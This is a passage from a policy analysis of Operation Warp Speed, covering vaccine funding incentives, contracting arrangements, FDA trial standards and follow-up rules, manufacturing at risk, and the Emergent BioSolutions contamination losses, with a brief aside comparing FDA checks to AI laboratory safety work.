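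Under pure push funding, the government pays each company's $1 billion and spends $5 billion in total, however many succeed.

A mixed program might reimburse 85% of each company's costs and offer a reward for success to cover the other 15%. The reimbursements come to 5 × $0.85 billion, or $4.25 billion. Each company now risks only $150 million of its own money, so the weakest needs a reward of $1.5 billion instead of $10 billion. The expected cost of the rewards is 1.5 × $1.5 billion, or $2.25 billion, which brings the expected total to $6.5 billion.

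The table shows each company's break-even reward and its expected profit if every successful company gets the amount the weakest one needs. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Chance of success | Break-even reward, pure pull | Expected profit at a reward of 10 | Break-even reward, 85% reimbursed | Expected profit at a reward of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
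| 30% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Total profit | | 10.0 | | 1.50 |

The difference between $15 billion and $5 billion is all profit for the four stronger companies, which would have taken part for less. Economists call this profit an information rent, because companies can collect it when the government does not know their costs and chances of success well enough to offer each one its own price. If officials knew these, they could pay each company its break-even reward, and pure pull funding would also cost an expected $5 billion.

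Warp Speed negotiated with each company separately. Johnson & Johnson's agreement came to $10 a dose, about half of Pfizer's price, though the government had also paid for Johnson & Johnson's development. The example therefore probably overstates what a purchase-only program would have cost.

Pure push funding is cheapest in the example because the example assumes that companies report their costs honestly and work just as hard when someone else is paying. In practice, a company might spend the money on a favorite project with little prospect of success, or charge the program for overhead from its other business. Officials might also overlook a serious developer they had never heard of. If full reimbursement led the five companies to inflate their costs by 30%, pure push funding would cost $6.5 billion, the same as the mixture. D’Souza and colleagues take the 85% figure from a 2021 paper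 by Ahuja and colleagues, and suggest that having companies pay the remaining 15% themselves may be enough to discourage such behavior.

D'Souza and colleagues also argue that push funding makes sense when speed matters. Officials can direct and pay a company to start building factories early, whereas pull funding requires them to set delivery dates and attach bonuses or penalties. But a company can miss a date for reasons outside its control, and few companies would accept a penalty as large as the harm that a late vaccine does in a pandemic. Push funding also makes sense for risks that the government partly controls, such as whether it changes the approval guidelines or honors its promise to buy.

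### Why officials must be able to describe the product

A purchase promise works only if both sides can tell whether the company has delivered what it promised. Warp Speed's countable goal made that possible. Officials could also tie payment to the FDA's decision, so buyers did not have to judge the trial results themselves.

In remarks quoted in Quillette's *Warp Speed*, a review of a book by the HHS official Paul Mango, the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that a great advantage of pull funding is that a government can offer a prize without first judging scientific theories or research teams. It needs only a believable offer and a clear measure of how well the vaccine works. Pull funding can therefore reward a developer that officials would never have picked, but only for meeting the measure that officials chose. Operation Warp Speed's measure left out later variants.

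D'Souza and colleagues argue in a draft that purchase promises would have been impractical for the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Nobody could have written a detailed description of an atomic bomb or a lunar spacecraft far in advance. The government also wanted only a few for its own use, whereas Warp Speed needed hundreds of millions of doses and could pay companies for each one.

A purchase contract needs a product that a company can offer at a price, and a company cannot sensibly quote a price for equipment whose requirements keep changing. Apollo's goal of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home was clear and easy to check, but engineers were still working out what the rockets and landing craft had to do while they were building them. The Manhattan Project had a similar problem with enriched uranium, the bomb's essential material. It had to pay for large plants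 using three untried enrichment methods before anyone knew which would work, and it ended up using some material from each.

### Other transaction agreements

Most of the six developers signed other transaction agreements, which are federal agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules. The two sides can negotiate almost every term from scratch. Agencies can use these agreements only where Congress has given them the authority, and often do so to attract companies that do not normally work for the government and are wary of its accounting requirements or its claims on their inventions.

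GAO found that seven of these agreements accounted for $8.9 billion, or 43% of what HHS and the Defense Department had committed to vaccine development and manufacturing by March 2021. Officials told the auditors that speed was one of the main reasons for using them. The government took a median of 54 days from asking for proposals to making an award, excluding one agreement that predated the pandemic. GAO had earlier found medians of nearly ten months for 11 Defense Department prototype agreements and about nine months for 129 weapons contracts.

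Those comparisons probably overstate the importance of the form of agreement. Weapons contracts are very different from vaccine contracts, and officials also saved time in other ways, such as adding vaccine projects to existing agreements. The government used ordinary procurement contracts for Moderna's $5.3 billion and for Pfizer's later doses. Some Defense Department officials told GAO that other transaction agreements are not always faster. Much of the speed probably came from the emergency.

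The flexibility may have mattered more. HHS used a 2017 agreement with Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's vaccine arm, to move the company quickly from other vaccines to COVID-19. A senior HHS official said a procurement contract would not have allowed that shift. Other officials valued the freedom to pay by milestone and to negotiate special terms on termination and intellectual property.

HHS needed the Defense Department partly because HHS could use these agreements only for advanced research and development, while the Defense Department could also use them for prototypes and production. HHS was also short of contracting staff. The Army therefore signed several of the vaccine agreements as "prototype" projects.

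"Prototype project" was an awkward label for Pfizer's work, which consisted of delivering 100 million doses. Had Pfizer completed the project, the Army could have signed a follow-on production agreement without holding a competition. But Pfizer was still far from finished when the two sides began discussing more doses in December, so the Army bought them under ordinary contracts. The Army included the same follow-on provision in its award to Sanofi, whose prototype project was due to run for four years, until September 2024.

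### The company between the Army and the developers

The Army made its awards to Johnson & Johnson, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi through a private company, Advanced Technology International (ATI). ATI manages consortia, which are groups of companies, universities and other organizations interested in a particular field of government work. In 2016 the Army had signed a 20-year agreement with one of these groups, covering medical defense, with a ceiling of $10 billion. Officials could therefore request vaccine proposals from the group's existing members, who already had general terms to start from.

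ATI distributed the Army's requests, checked that proposals were complete and handled much of the paperwork. Government officials chose the winners and decided how much each would get. The four vaccine awards and one for Regeneron's antibody treatment took 45 days on average.

ATI waived its fixed fee for COVID-19 work and received about 0.12% of the money that passed through it to cover its support services. Pfizer's award letter, which HHS published, set aside $97,500 for ATI's administrative costs, compared with $1.95 billion for the project.

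### Objections to the contracts

The arrangement made it hard for the public to see where the money went. The federal contracts database listed ATI as the recipient of $7.2 billion, but nearly all of it went to five drug companies. When NPR (2020) asked HHS for the $1.6 billion Novavax contract, the department said it had "no records" of one. Kathryn Ardizzone, a lawyer at the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, doubted that the public could use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain agreements held by a private firm. *Pfizer's Power*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes a clause that barred Pfizer and the government from announcing anything about their deal without each other's written consent, except where the law required disclosure.

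HHS did release several of the contracts on November 8, 2020, according to *Some Operation Warp Speed 3rd party contracts lack consumer protections* in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. ATI's staff told GAO that its websites gave some information on which members had won awards and how much they had received. Defense Department officials said they were proposing changes to the database, but an interagency board would have to approve them. Some of the information was therefore public, but much of it came out only after the companies had been at work for months, and the government had blacked out large parts of Moderna's contract.

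Critics also objected to the patent terms. When the government pays for research, it normally keeps a "march-in" right, which lets it allow others to make the invention in certain circumstances. According to WBGO (2020), many of the contracts released by then omitted the government's right to intervene if a company charged an unreasonable price. Johnson & Johnson's contract allowed the government to step in only during a public health emergency. James Love, also of Knowledge Ecology International, argued that the pandemic justified going further, with terms under which the government might own the patents.

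HHS officials told GAO that many biomedical organizations cannot or will not accept the conditions in ordinary government contracts, and that they used other transaction agreements partly so they could negotiate patent terms. This argument is convincing for Pfizer, which could develop its vaccine without federal money, but weaker for smaller companies. Moderna signed an ordinary procurement contract, and Novavax accepted patent and data terms that were better for taxpayers than those in some other companies' agreements. HHS also gave up some of its bargaining power in May 2020, when it made its first award to AstraZeneca before settling what intellectual property rights the government would get. Officials said this let the company start work quickly.

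The objection about price overlaps with the one about patents, because the rights that critics said the contracts lacked were partly a defense against high prices. Azar would presumably answer that the contracts fixed a price before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. He had disliked BARDA's earlier half-billion-dollar grant because it set no price. For the doses the government ordered, a fixed price is better protection than a right to object later. But it does not limit what a company can charge after the government stops buying, when the missing rights could matter most.

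Officials also relaxed safeguards meant to prevent waste. The Defense Department normally needs written approval from one of its most senior officials before it signs a prototype agreement worth more than $500 million, and it must tell Congress 30 days in advance. The CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, let it delegate the approval and tell Congress afterward. The Army used both exceptions for all five of its vaccine agreements and notified Congress within a week of each award. The Army also made awards to AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi before agreeing on basic terms such as the total cost, and settled those terms two to five months later.

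Officials defended these shortcuts as a way to let companies start immediately. D'Souza and colleagues make the economic case that failing to get a vaccine would have cost far more than overspending on one. In their earlier draft, however, they acknowledge that Warp Speed spent its large budget with fewer of the usual checks against waste, fraud and abuse.

The need for speed does not excuse every lapse GAO found. The agencies had failed to properly identify at least $1.6 billion of their agreements in the database, though entering the names of the companies that got the money would have taken very little time. GAO also examined six COVID-19 agreements in which the Defense Department used ATI, and found no adequate record that officials had considered the risk of a contractor influencing government decisions. The agencies accepted 11 of GAO's 14 recommendations.

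### Protection from lawsuits

The vaccine companies also received protection from most lawsuits over injuries. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 allows the health secretary to grant this protection during a public health emergency. Azar issued a declaration under the law in March 2020, effective February 4. It covered the companies that made and distributed the vaccines and the people who gave the shots.

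Someone who believes a COVID-19 vaccine injured them generally cannot sue the manufacturer. The law makes an exception when willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Otherwise, people with serious injuries can apply to a federal fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, for medical costs and lost income. They usually must apply within a year of vaccination.

Companies wanted protection from lawsuits because even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If a vaccine seriously harmed one person in 100,000, a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers might include no cases, but vaccinating 100 million people would harm about 1,000. D'Souza and colleagues note that some of the authorized vaccines did have extremely rare side effects, which led to limits on their use. A company selling doses for $10 or $20 each would have struggled to estimate the cost of the lawsuits,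 let alone insure against them.

The liability protection covered Pfizer too, even though the company had turned down development money. It shifted part of the risk to injured people, who had to rely on a compensation fund with a short filing deadline instead of the courts. It also left FDA review as the main legal check on whether a vaccine was safe enough to use.

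## Setting the trials and the standard of proof

After signing contracts, the government still had to decide how to determine whether a vaccine worked. Federal officials came closest to directing research at this stage. They helped design the large trials of five of the six developers, and the FDA told all six how much evidence it expected. The companies formally remained in charge of their trials, however, and Moderna argued with government scientists about how to run its own.

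### A shared design for five developers

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the National Institutes of Health, set up the COVID-19 Prevention Network in the spring of 2020. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* (Mena Lora, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes how the institute combined research networks it already funded, several of which worked on HIV, and added sites run by the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs. Each large trial used 86 to 130 sites, some from the network and some supplied by the companies' contractors.

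Company executives, academics and government scientists worked out the trial designs together, and American and European regulators often attended their meetings. They agreed on common endpoints, the outcomes that a trial counts. The main one was symptomatic COVID-19 confirmed by a laboratory test, and every trial defined severe disease in the same way. But Johnson & Johnson left mild cases out of its main count, and Novavax started counting 7 days after the last dose, while the others waited 14.

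One board of 11 independent experts monitored all five trials. Volunteers and their doctors did not know who had received a vaccine or a placebo, but the board could see the unblinded results as they came in and recommend changes. Despite the urgency, AstraZeneca's trial was put on hold after a volunteer in another trial of the same vaccine developed inflammation of the spinal cord, and Johnson & Johnson paused its trial to investigate an unexplained illness.

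Pfizer, which had turned down development money, ran its trial to its own design. Its vaccine did as well as any, so a company with Pfizer's experience evidently did not need the shared design to run a good trial. Common endpoints let researchers pool and compare results from 136,382 volunteers, for instance to look for antibody levels that predict protection. *Vaccine Preparedness for the Next Influenza Pandemic* notes that important COVID-19 studies with different endpoints and laboratory tests were hard to compare.

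Central coordination was not always faster. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*, an account of BARDA's experience, rates direct partnership with a developer, using the developer's own trial staff, as the most successful model BARDA tried. Its main example is Regeneron's antibody treatment, which went from the start of its phase 3 trial in June 2020 to authorization in November.

Moderna had much less experience. Its largest trial before COVID-19 had involved about 250 patients, and it now planned one with 30,000. *Moderna spars with U.S. scientists over COVID-19 vaccine trials* (The Japan Times, 2020) cites three unnamed people familiar with the project, who said that the company delivered its trial plans late and resisted experts' advice, which helped delay the start by more than two weeks. According to Fierce Biotech, Moderna also wanted a lower threshold for proving that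 its vaccine worked. If so, it lost that argument, because all five trials used the same threshold. The company denied any missteps but acknowledged "differences of opinion."

### What 50% efficacy meant

In *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, published on June 30, 2020, the FDA asked for a measured efficacy of at least 50%, meaning that the vaccine reduced illness by at least half compared with a placebo. It also asked that the lower end of the confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data, be above 30%.

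If a trial has two groups of equal size, and 100 people fall ill in the placebo group and 50 in the vaccine group, the measured efficacy is 1 − 50/100, or 50%. With 150 cases in all, the usual 95% interval runs from about 30% to 64%, so its lower end is right at the limit. If the split were 20 to 10, the measured efficacy would still be 50%, but the interval would run from below zero to about 77%, and the vaccine might be useless. The network's statisticians planned for about 150 cases per trial, which they expected to take around six months.

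The efficacy criterion mainly constrained weak vaccines, because a very good vaccine needs far fewer cases to meet it. If 47 cases occur in the placebo group and 3 in a vaccine group of the same size, efficacy is 94%, and the lower end of the confidence interval is already near 80%. The FDA allowed companies to analyze results early, as long as they met the same criterion and applied a statistical correction for analyzing the data more than once.

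A weak vaccine could do harm even if it was safe. FDA slides on the standard warn that a weak one could interfere with the testing of better vaccines. Later developers might also have to show only that their products were not much worse than the first, so standards could slip a little with each comparison. And the more vaccines companies tested, the more likely a poor one was to pass under a loose rule.

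### Overlapping the steps

The FDA also told companies they could save time by combining trial phases and relying on data from earlier products made with the same technology. The large trials still had to be randomized, blinded and placebo-controlled.

Some animals given experimental vaccines against SARS or MERS developed lung damage when researchers later exposed them to the virus. Infants given an early vaccine against RSV, another respiratory virus, had suffered something similar. The FDA used the term enhanced respiratory disease for cases where vaccination makes a later infection worse. Researchers normally look for it by vaccinating animals and then infecting them. The FDA let companies begin the first human trials before finishing these studies if a candidate produced the right kind of immune response, but it expected them to address the danger before enrolling large numbers of people.

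GAO found that at least half of the six companies started phase 1 without having completed certain animal studies. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had begun it before its phase 1 trial ended, based on early results. One company told the auditors that it reviewed its phase 2 results in three weeks before moving on, instead of the usual six months.

One company said that the faster schedule left no time to find the smallest dose that worked, so it chose a dose with the best chance of success and accepted that this might be more than people needed. When vaccine is scarce, a smaller dose lets the same supply cover more people. The choice sacrificed efficiency more than safety, since the company tested the dose it chose.

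### Moderna slows down for a better sample

The FDA "strongly encouraged" but did not require companies to enroll the racial and ethnic minorities that COVID-19 had hit hardest. Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, was pressing for more minority volunteers than Moderna had enrolled. By August 28 Moderna had enrolled 17,458 volunteers, 24% of them from minority groups, according to Health Law Daily's *Moderna Slows Enrollment In Large COVID-19 Vaccine Trial* (2020). In mid-September about 7% of Moderna's volunteers were Black, compared with 13% of the U.S. population. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Black Americans were catching the disease at almost three times the rate of white Americans and were twice as likely to die of it.

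On September 4 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, announced that the company was slowing enrollment to include more minority participants. "I would rather we have higher diverse participants and take one extra week," he said, in The Business Standard's *Moderna slows trial enrollment to include minorities at risk of Covid-19*. Moderna's shares fell 7% that morning. Reuters' *Moderna vaccine trial contractors fail to enroll enough minorities, prompting slowdown* (2020) traced the shortage of minority participants to the private contractors Moderna had hired to find volunteers. Academic researchers with long-standing ties to minority communities helped make up the shortfall.

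By October 2 the minority share had reached 33%. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, drawing on FDA documents, reports that 9.7% of volunteers in the final trial were Black, 20% were Hispanic and 63.3% were non-Hispanic white. Mena Lora and colleagues give a minority share of 56%, which cannot describe the same group of people. They may have counted only the federal network's sites.

The slowdown improved the sample without making it fully representative. It probably caused little delay, because more than half of the planned 30,000 volunteers had already joined and the FDA's next rule depended on how long the typical volunteer had been under observation. No official ordered the change, but Moderna had good reason to expect trouble if it carried on as before. The government was paying for much of the trial, its scientists wanted a broader sample, and the FDA had said in writing that it wanted one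 too.

### Two months of follow-up and the November election

Medical Xpress' *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) recounts that President Trump often said a vaccine might arrive before the November 3 election. FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn had told the Senate in June that the agency would keep its standards. In September, he and Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine center, said that further guidance on emergency authorization was coming, and newspapers reported that the agency would ask for about two months of follow-up. Reports followed that the White House had blocked the guidance.

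On October 6 the FDA included some of its advice in briefing papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. Hours later it issued the full guidance, according to *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Accounts of why the guidance was delayed conflict. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020) attributes several weeks of the delay to opposition from the administration. Two unnamed officials said in KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) that the guidance had simply gone through review.

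The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) kept the 50% threshold and added safety requirements. Companies should follow phase 3 volunteers for a median of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half of them should be observed for that long. The follow-up for serious side effects should cover well over 3,000 vaccinated people for at least a month. The placebo group should include about five or more severe cases of COVID-19, so that the FDA could see whether severe cases were more common among vaccinated people, as they would be if a vaccine made the disease worse.

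The FDA asked for more than the legal minimum for an emergency authorization because millions of healthy people would take the vaccines. The two months of safety data it requested were a compromise. A license application typically includes six months, but most side effects appear within about six weeks of vaccination, according to GAO.

The rule made authorization before the election practically impossible. Moderna's 15,000th volunteer, the halfway point of its enrollment, had joined by August 28. The second dose came four weeks later, around September 25, so two months of follow-up would end around November 25. Pfizer's schedule was also too tight. Its trial started on July 27, and Roll Call calculated that only people who had enrolled by late July would have two months of follow-up by the end of October.

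The guidance was not formally binding, and Hahn worked for Azar, who worked for the president. But the FDA was hard to overrule because its criteria were public, it had promised an open meeting of outside advisers before any authorization, and the drug industry supported clear standards. A company that had spent months on a trial also had little to gain from a vaccine that people believed the White House had forced through.

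### The results

Both mRNA vaccines reached about 95% efficacy, nearly twice the threshold, and the FDA authorized them in December 2020 based on a median follow-up of about two months. By the end of the blinded part of Moderna's trial, 744 people in the placebo group and 55 in the vaccine group had developed Covid-19. There were 106 severe cases in the placebo group and 2 in the vaccine group, so the trial showed no sign that vaccination made the disease worse.

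Mena Lora and colleagues report the main results of the five trials with shared endpoints as follows.

| Developer | Doses | Efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 2 | 94.1% | 89.3% to 96.8% |
| Novavax | 2 | 90.4% | 82.9% to 94.6% |
| AstraZeneca | 2 | 74.0% | 65.3% to 80.5% |
| Johnson & Johnson | 1 | 66.9% | 59.0% to 73.4% |
| Sanofi, with GSK | 2 | 64.7% | 46.6% to 77.2% |

All five vaccines passed, though the figure for Sanofi comes from a later version of its vaccine. Their ranking by efficacy is less certain than it looks because the trials took place under different conditions. Moderna enrolled its volunteers in the United States before any major variant appeared there, while Johnson & Johnson also ran its trial in South Africa and Latin America, where variants spread. The efficacy of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had fallen to 56.3% by the final analysis, probably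 because of variants and waning immunity.

The FDA's decision determined when the government would pay for Pfizer's doses. No equivalent test exists for safety work at AI laboratories. Under the FDA's rules, companies could shorten the gaps between trial phases and run animal studies alongside human ones, but they could not authorize their own vaccines or shorten the two months of observation, even with more money.

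### Whether the FDA was still too slow

Some people drew the opposite lesson from the autumn of 2020, that the FDA was too cautious. The pandemic was costing the country $26 billion a day, so a month of extra follow-up would have cost almost $800 billion if it delayed the end of the pandemic by a month. People were dying every day of a disease that a successful vaccine could prevent, and the trials had shown very high efficacy long before anyone could measure rare side effects.

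That sum is an upper limit, because authorizing the vaccine a month earlier would not have produced an extra month's supply. Pfizer was already behind on its deliveries in December. Still, the first doses went to people at high risk, so even a small early supply would have saved lives.

Krause and Gruber (2020), both senior FDA vaccine officials, argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that public confidence in an authorized vaccine would depend on the rigor of the criteria, including the length of follow-up. According to an FDA (2020) summary of their meeting, the agency's outside advisers broadly agreed that the October standard was a minimum, and some worried that two months of follow-up was too short.

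Early authorization also limits the evidence that trials can collect. Once people could get an authorized vaccine, it was hard to ask volunteers to stay on a placebo, and from December 14 those in three of the trials became eligible to find out which they had received. Novavax partly avoided this problem by giving every remaining volunteer a second set of injections, with vaccine for those who had first received placebo and placebo for the rest. Everyone got the vaccine, but nobody knew which set contained it. An authorization in October would have broken up the comparison groups two months sooner, when less was known about how long protection lasted.

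The critics have a better case about the weeks after the follow-up was complete. By the estimate above, Moderna's median volunteer reached two months of follow-up by about November 25, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 18. Shortening that three-week gap would not have affected the trial data, though the FDA still had to check the results of a 30,000-person trial and discuss them with its advisers in public.

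## Building factories and making doses before the results

When the FDA authorized the first two vaccines in December 2020, the companies already had millions of doses in storage. They had manufactured at risk, building capacity and making doses before anyone knew whether regulators would approve them. This shortened the wait between a successful trial and a large supply. It also led to hundreds of millions of doses being lost at a factory in Baltimore, where federal officials paid for speed despite repeated warnings about cleanliness and training.

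### How production started during the trials

Experts told GAO that most vaccine plants were already in use before the pandemic, so vaccine developers had to build new capacity or take over lines that made other products. Pfizer built new plants and managed them itself. Four other developers made their bulk vaccine at sites in a BARDA network, according to BioCentury's interview *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021). Some of these sites belonged to contract manufacturers, which make drugs to another company's recipe.

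The government reserved space in these plants early. In May 2020 HHS signed an agreement with Emergent BioSolutions, which ran the Baltimore plant. After later changes the agreement was worth about $650 million, of which $542 million reserved production lines at three Maryland sites until the end of 2021, at about $27 million a month, according to *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), a staff memo from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Emergent set the fee by estimating how many batches it could make and the price of each. The fee counted toward the bill for any vaccine Emergent made for the program, but HHS had to pay it even if Emergent made none, and could not carry unused time over to another month.

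Carlo de Notaristefani, the program's lead manufacturing adviser, reported in June that most of the large equipment at Emergent's Baltimore factory did not suit the new vaccines. HHS then gave Emergent $85.5 million to expand capacity and $22.8 million for equipment to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

Next, the developer transferred its process to the factory. For a viral-vector vaccine, that meant handing over stocks of cells and seed virus, with instructions for growing the cells and infecting them to produce the vaccine. Small differences between plants could cause problems. AstraZeneca licensed production to several factories around the world, and *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) reports that differences between them led to errors in the company's trials, which delayed approval.

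The factory also had to validate the process by making repeated batches at full scale and showing that every batch met the same specification. Regulators approve each factory separately, and a company that changes a supplier has to recertify its process. By January 2021 Pfizer and Moderna had finished validation, while AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson had only begun. Novavax was running its phase 3 trial but had not finished scaling up.

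In the last manufacturing stage, called fill-finish, workers sealed the bulk vaccine into sterile vials, and the company stored the doses until the FDA made its decision. Emergent began making commercial batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July 2020, about a month before AstraZeneca's final U.S. trial started.

### Who paid if a candidate failed

Slaoui told BioCentury that the government took 80% or 100% of the financial risk for the five developers that accepted push funding, which paid for research, factory work and unusable doses. Pfizer carried its own risk, and Slaoui described the government's promise to buy its doses as mainly a financial incentive to take that risk.

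Doses of an effective vaccine can also go to waste because of manufacturing errors. The manufacturer controls that risk, so it should normally bear the loss. HHS weakened Emergent's incentive to prevent such errors at its Baltimore plant by paying the company a reservation fee whether or not the plant produced anything. In July 2020 Emergent's finance chief told investors that reserving the space involved minimal costs, and he named the fees as one of the main reasons for the company's higher profit margin.

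### What three months were worth

Building a factory before the trial result saves the shorter of two periods, the time needed to prepare the factory and the time until the result. Suppose the factory takes six months to prepare. If the result is nine months away, a company that waits for it has vaccine after fifteen months, and one that starts now has it after nine, which saves six months. If the result is only three months away, the company that waits has vaccine after nine months and the one that starts now has it after six, which saves three.

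Ahuja and colleagues assumed that the capacity companies had actually installed saved three months, and valued that time at $389.9 billion to the United States, or about $130 billion a month. D'Souza and colleagues take their $390 billion figure from this estimate. The capacity was enough to vaccinate about 450 million people a year, or 37.5 million a month. At that rate, vaccinations starting in January 2021 would reach 70% of Americans, about 230 million people, by July. If nobody had built early, the same vaccinations would have finished in October.

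The calculation rests on several assumptions about the harm that the vaccines prevented:

- The pandemic was costing countries between 5% and 20% of their economic output, a range taken from the World Bank. For the United States, 5% is roughly $90 billion a month.
- COVID-19 was killing 200,000 people a month worldwide, spread across countries in proportion to population. Each American death counts as about $1 million, because the model values a full life at $7 million and assumes that the average victim lost 10 years out of 71.
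- Treatments and other measures would have removed half of the harm before a vaccine arrived.
- Vaccinating 70% of the population would end the harm completely, and the first doses, given to the most vulnerable, would do far more good than later ones.
- Without early building, companies would have needed only three months after approval to scale up.

Some of these assumptions make the estimate too low. Under the second, the United States would have had about 8,500 deaths a month, but GAO counted about 449,000 by early February 2021, or about 40,000 a month from the previous March. The economists later called the 50% reduction too optimistic and the three-month scale-up very ambitious. Their figure of $130 billion a month is about a sixth of the $26 billion a day that other economists had estimated.

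The model assumes that people would take the vaccine as fast as factories could make it, and that a vaccinated population would have no further losses. Refusals, delays in giving the shots and new variants all reduce the benefit. The economic loss is more uncertain than the number of deaths, because the top of the World Bank range is four times the bottom.

The same economists assume that capacity costs $10 for each course it can produce in a year, so capacity for 450 million courses would cost $4.5 billion. The government also had to pay for factories whose vaccines might fail, but even a total cost of $45 billion would have been a small fraction of the benefit.

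The $390 billion figure measures the value of early manufacturing by the whole industry. The program's share must be smaller, though how much smaller is unclear. The economists compared actual capacity with a case in which no company built anything early. But Pfizer built at its own risk and had orders from European countries, so it would probably have built some capacity without a U.S. contract.

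### Engineers, visas and borrowed staff

Federal officials also helped with problems that the companies could not easily solve with money. The Army Corps of Engineers assessed one manufacturing site and oversaw the construction of two more production suites there. It also supervised seven agreements to expand capacity, including at makers of glass vials and of the nutrient mixture in which cells grow. BARDA helped one developer find an additional manufacturer.

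Some of the machinery came from abroad and needed specialists to install, test and certify it. The State Department sped up the specialists' visas, and customs officials cleared equipment and supplies more quickly. The Defense Department lent 16 people to work in quality control at two vaccine plants until the plants could hire their own staff, and they were still there in January 2021.

Officials were most closely involved with Moderna and the smaller manufacturers. Slaoui told BioCentury that his team had helped Moderna order raw materials and bring in special machinery. At the plants that other developers used, the team worked with the companies' technical staff on equipment, hiring and validation. BARDA's specialists drew up a list of critical supplies that all six developers needed, and agencies put priority ratings on some orders.

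GAO relied largely on interviews with officials and companies and did not estimate how many weeks each kind of help saved. The visas, customs clearance and loan of military staff are the clearest examples of help that companies could not have bought.

### Why the doses came late

By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses to the government, about 32% of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna were due to provide by the end of March. They had two months to release the other 136 million. The program had not met its goal of 300 million doses.

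The 63.7 million figure understates how much vaccine existed, because it leaves out doses of vaccines that the FDA had not yet authorized. But those doses could not protect anyone until the agency authorized them, and even the companies with authorized vaccines were behind schedule. Pfizer had projected 40 million doses for 2020 and delivered about half.

Factories could not get materials fast enough. Staff at one plant told GAO they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had usually been ready to ship within a week. They had trouble getting certain chemicals and the disposable bags that line bioreactors. Glass vials and prefilled syringes were in short supply, some countries restricted exports, and industry groups reported a shortage of fill-finish plants. The same plant struggled to hire middle and senior managers, who answer technical questions and make sure workers follow safety and quality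 rules.

Paying vaccine companies to expand does little if they all compete for the same bags and vials. Pfizer argued that earlier investment in its supply chain would have let it expand faster. Ahuja and colleagues recommend that governments stockpile these supplies, or pay for spare capacity to make them, before the next pandemic. Warp Speed did support some suppliers, but only when demand was already surging.

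Vaccine factories also tend to raise output gradually. Expanding a plant can temporarily reduce supply, as happened when Pfizer shut a European plant for several weeks to prepare it for higher output. A program that begins paying for factories in May is therefore likely to have production problems well into the following year, even if the trials go perfectly.

### Contamination in Baltimore

Emergent's Bayview plant in Baltimore made bulk vaccine for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. The Trump administration had recommended the plant to both companies, which signed contracts with Emergent worth $482 million and $174 million, respectively. These contracts were in addition to the federal reservation fees.

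The plant had trouble with contamination from the start. In October and November 2020 Emergent discarded seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine because microbes had got into them. AstraZeneca sent a team, which concluded that poor cleaning was part of the cause. In December Johnson & Johnson lost about 30 million doses to contamination and equipment failure.

Cross-contamination was the problem that became public. On March 5, 2021, Johnson & Johnson found that a batch of its vaccine had failed a quality test, and further tests showed that the batch contained the virus used in AstraZeneca's vaccine. Emergent's investigation concluded that the batch had most likely come into contact with waste from the area where workers made the AstraZeneca product. Emergent told HHS about the problem on March 26, three weeks after the failed test. Press reports on March 31 put the loss at up to 15 million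 doses.

Congressional investigators later found much larger losses. Their final staff report, *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), put them at nearly 400 million doses. An update three months later, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), raised the total to about 525 million.

| Reason for the loss | Approximate doses |
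|---|---|
| Quality failures in late 2020 and early 2021 | 240 million |
| AstraZeneca vaccine that expired while in quarantine | 60 million |
| Six batches rejected or abandoned after production restarted in August 2021 | 90 million |
| Nine more batches from the same period, found unusable by August 2022 | 135 million |
| Total | 525 million |

These numbers are for bulk vaccine, measured by the doses it would have filled. A single Johnson & Johnson batch held about 15 million doses, so one mistake could waste that many. After tests showed they were safe, the FDA did release about 180 million doses that the plant had made before production stopped in April 2021.

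The loss probably slowed vaccination less in the United States than elsewhere, because the FDA had not authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine and the government had ordered only 100 million doses from Johnson & Johnson. Many countries were still short of vaccine, and BARDA's director said that some of the doses the FDA cleared went to international donations.

HHS ended the contract in November 2021 after paying Emergent $330 million, which left about $320 million unspent. It did not try to recover what it had paid, because some of the vaccine was usable. HHS could have terminated the contract for default, but chose a settlement to avoid a long legal fight. Johnson & Johnson spent more than $11 million fixing the problems, and AstraZeneca paid over $21 million for 18 batches that the plant abandoned or that failed inspection.

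### What an overseer could have seen

Federal agencies had found serious problems at Bayview before HHS awarded the contract on May 24, 2020, and they kept finding them afterward.

| Date | Who checked | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | BARDA | "Substantial evidence" that the site broke federal manufacturing standards |
| April 2020 | FDA | Untrained employees and poor separation of areas to prevent contamination or mix-ups |
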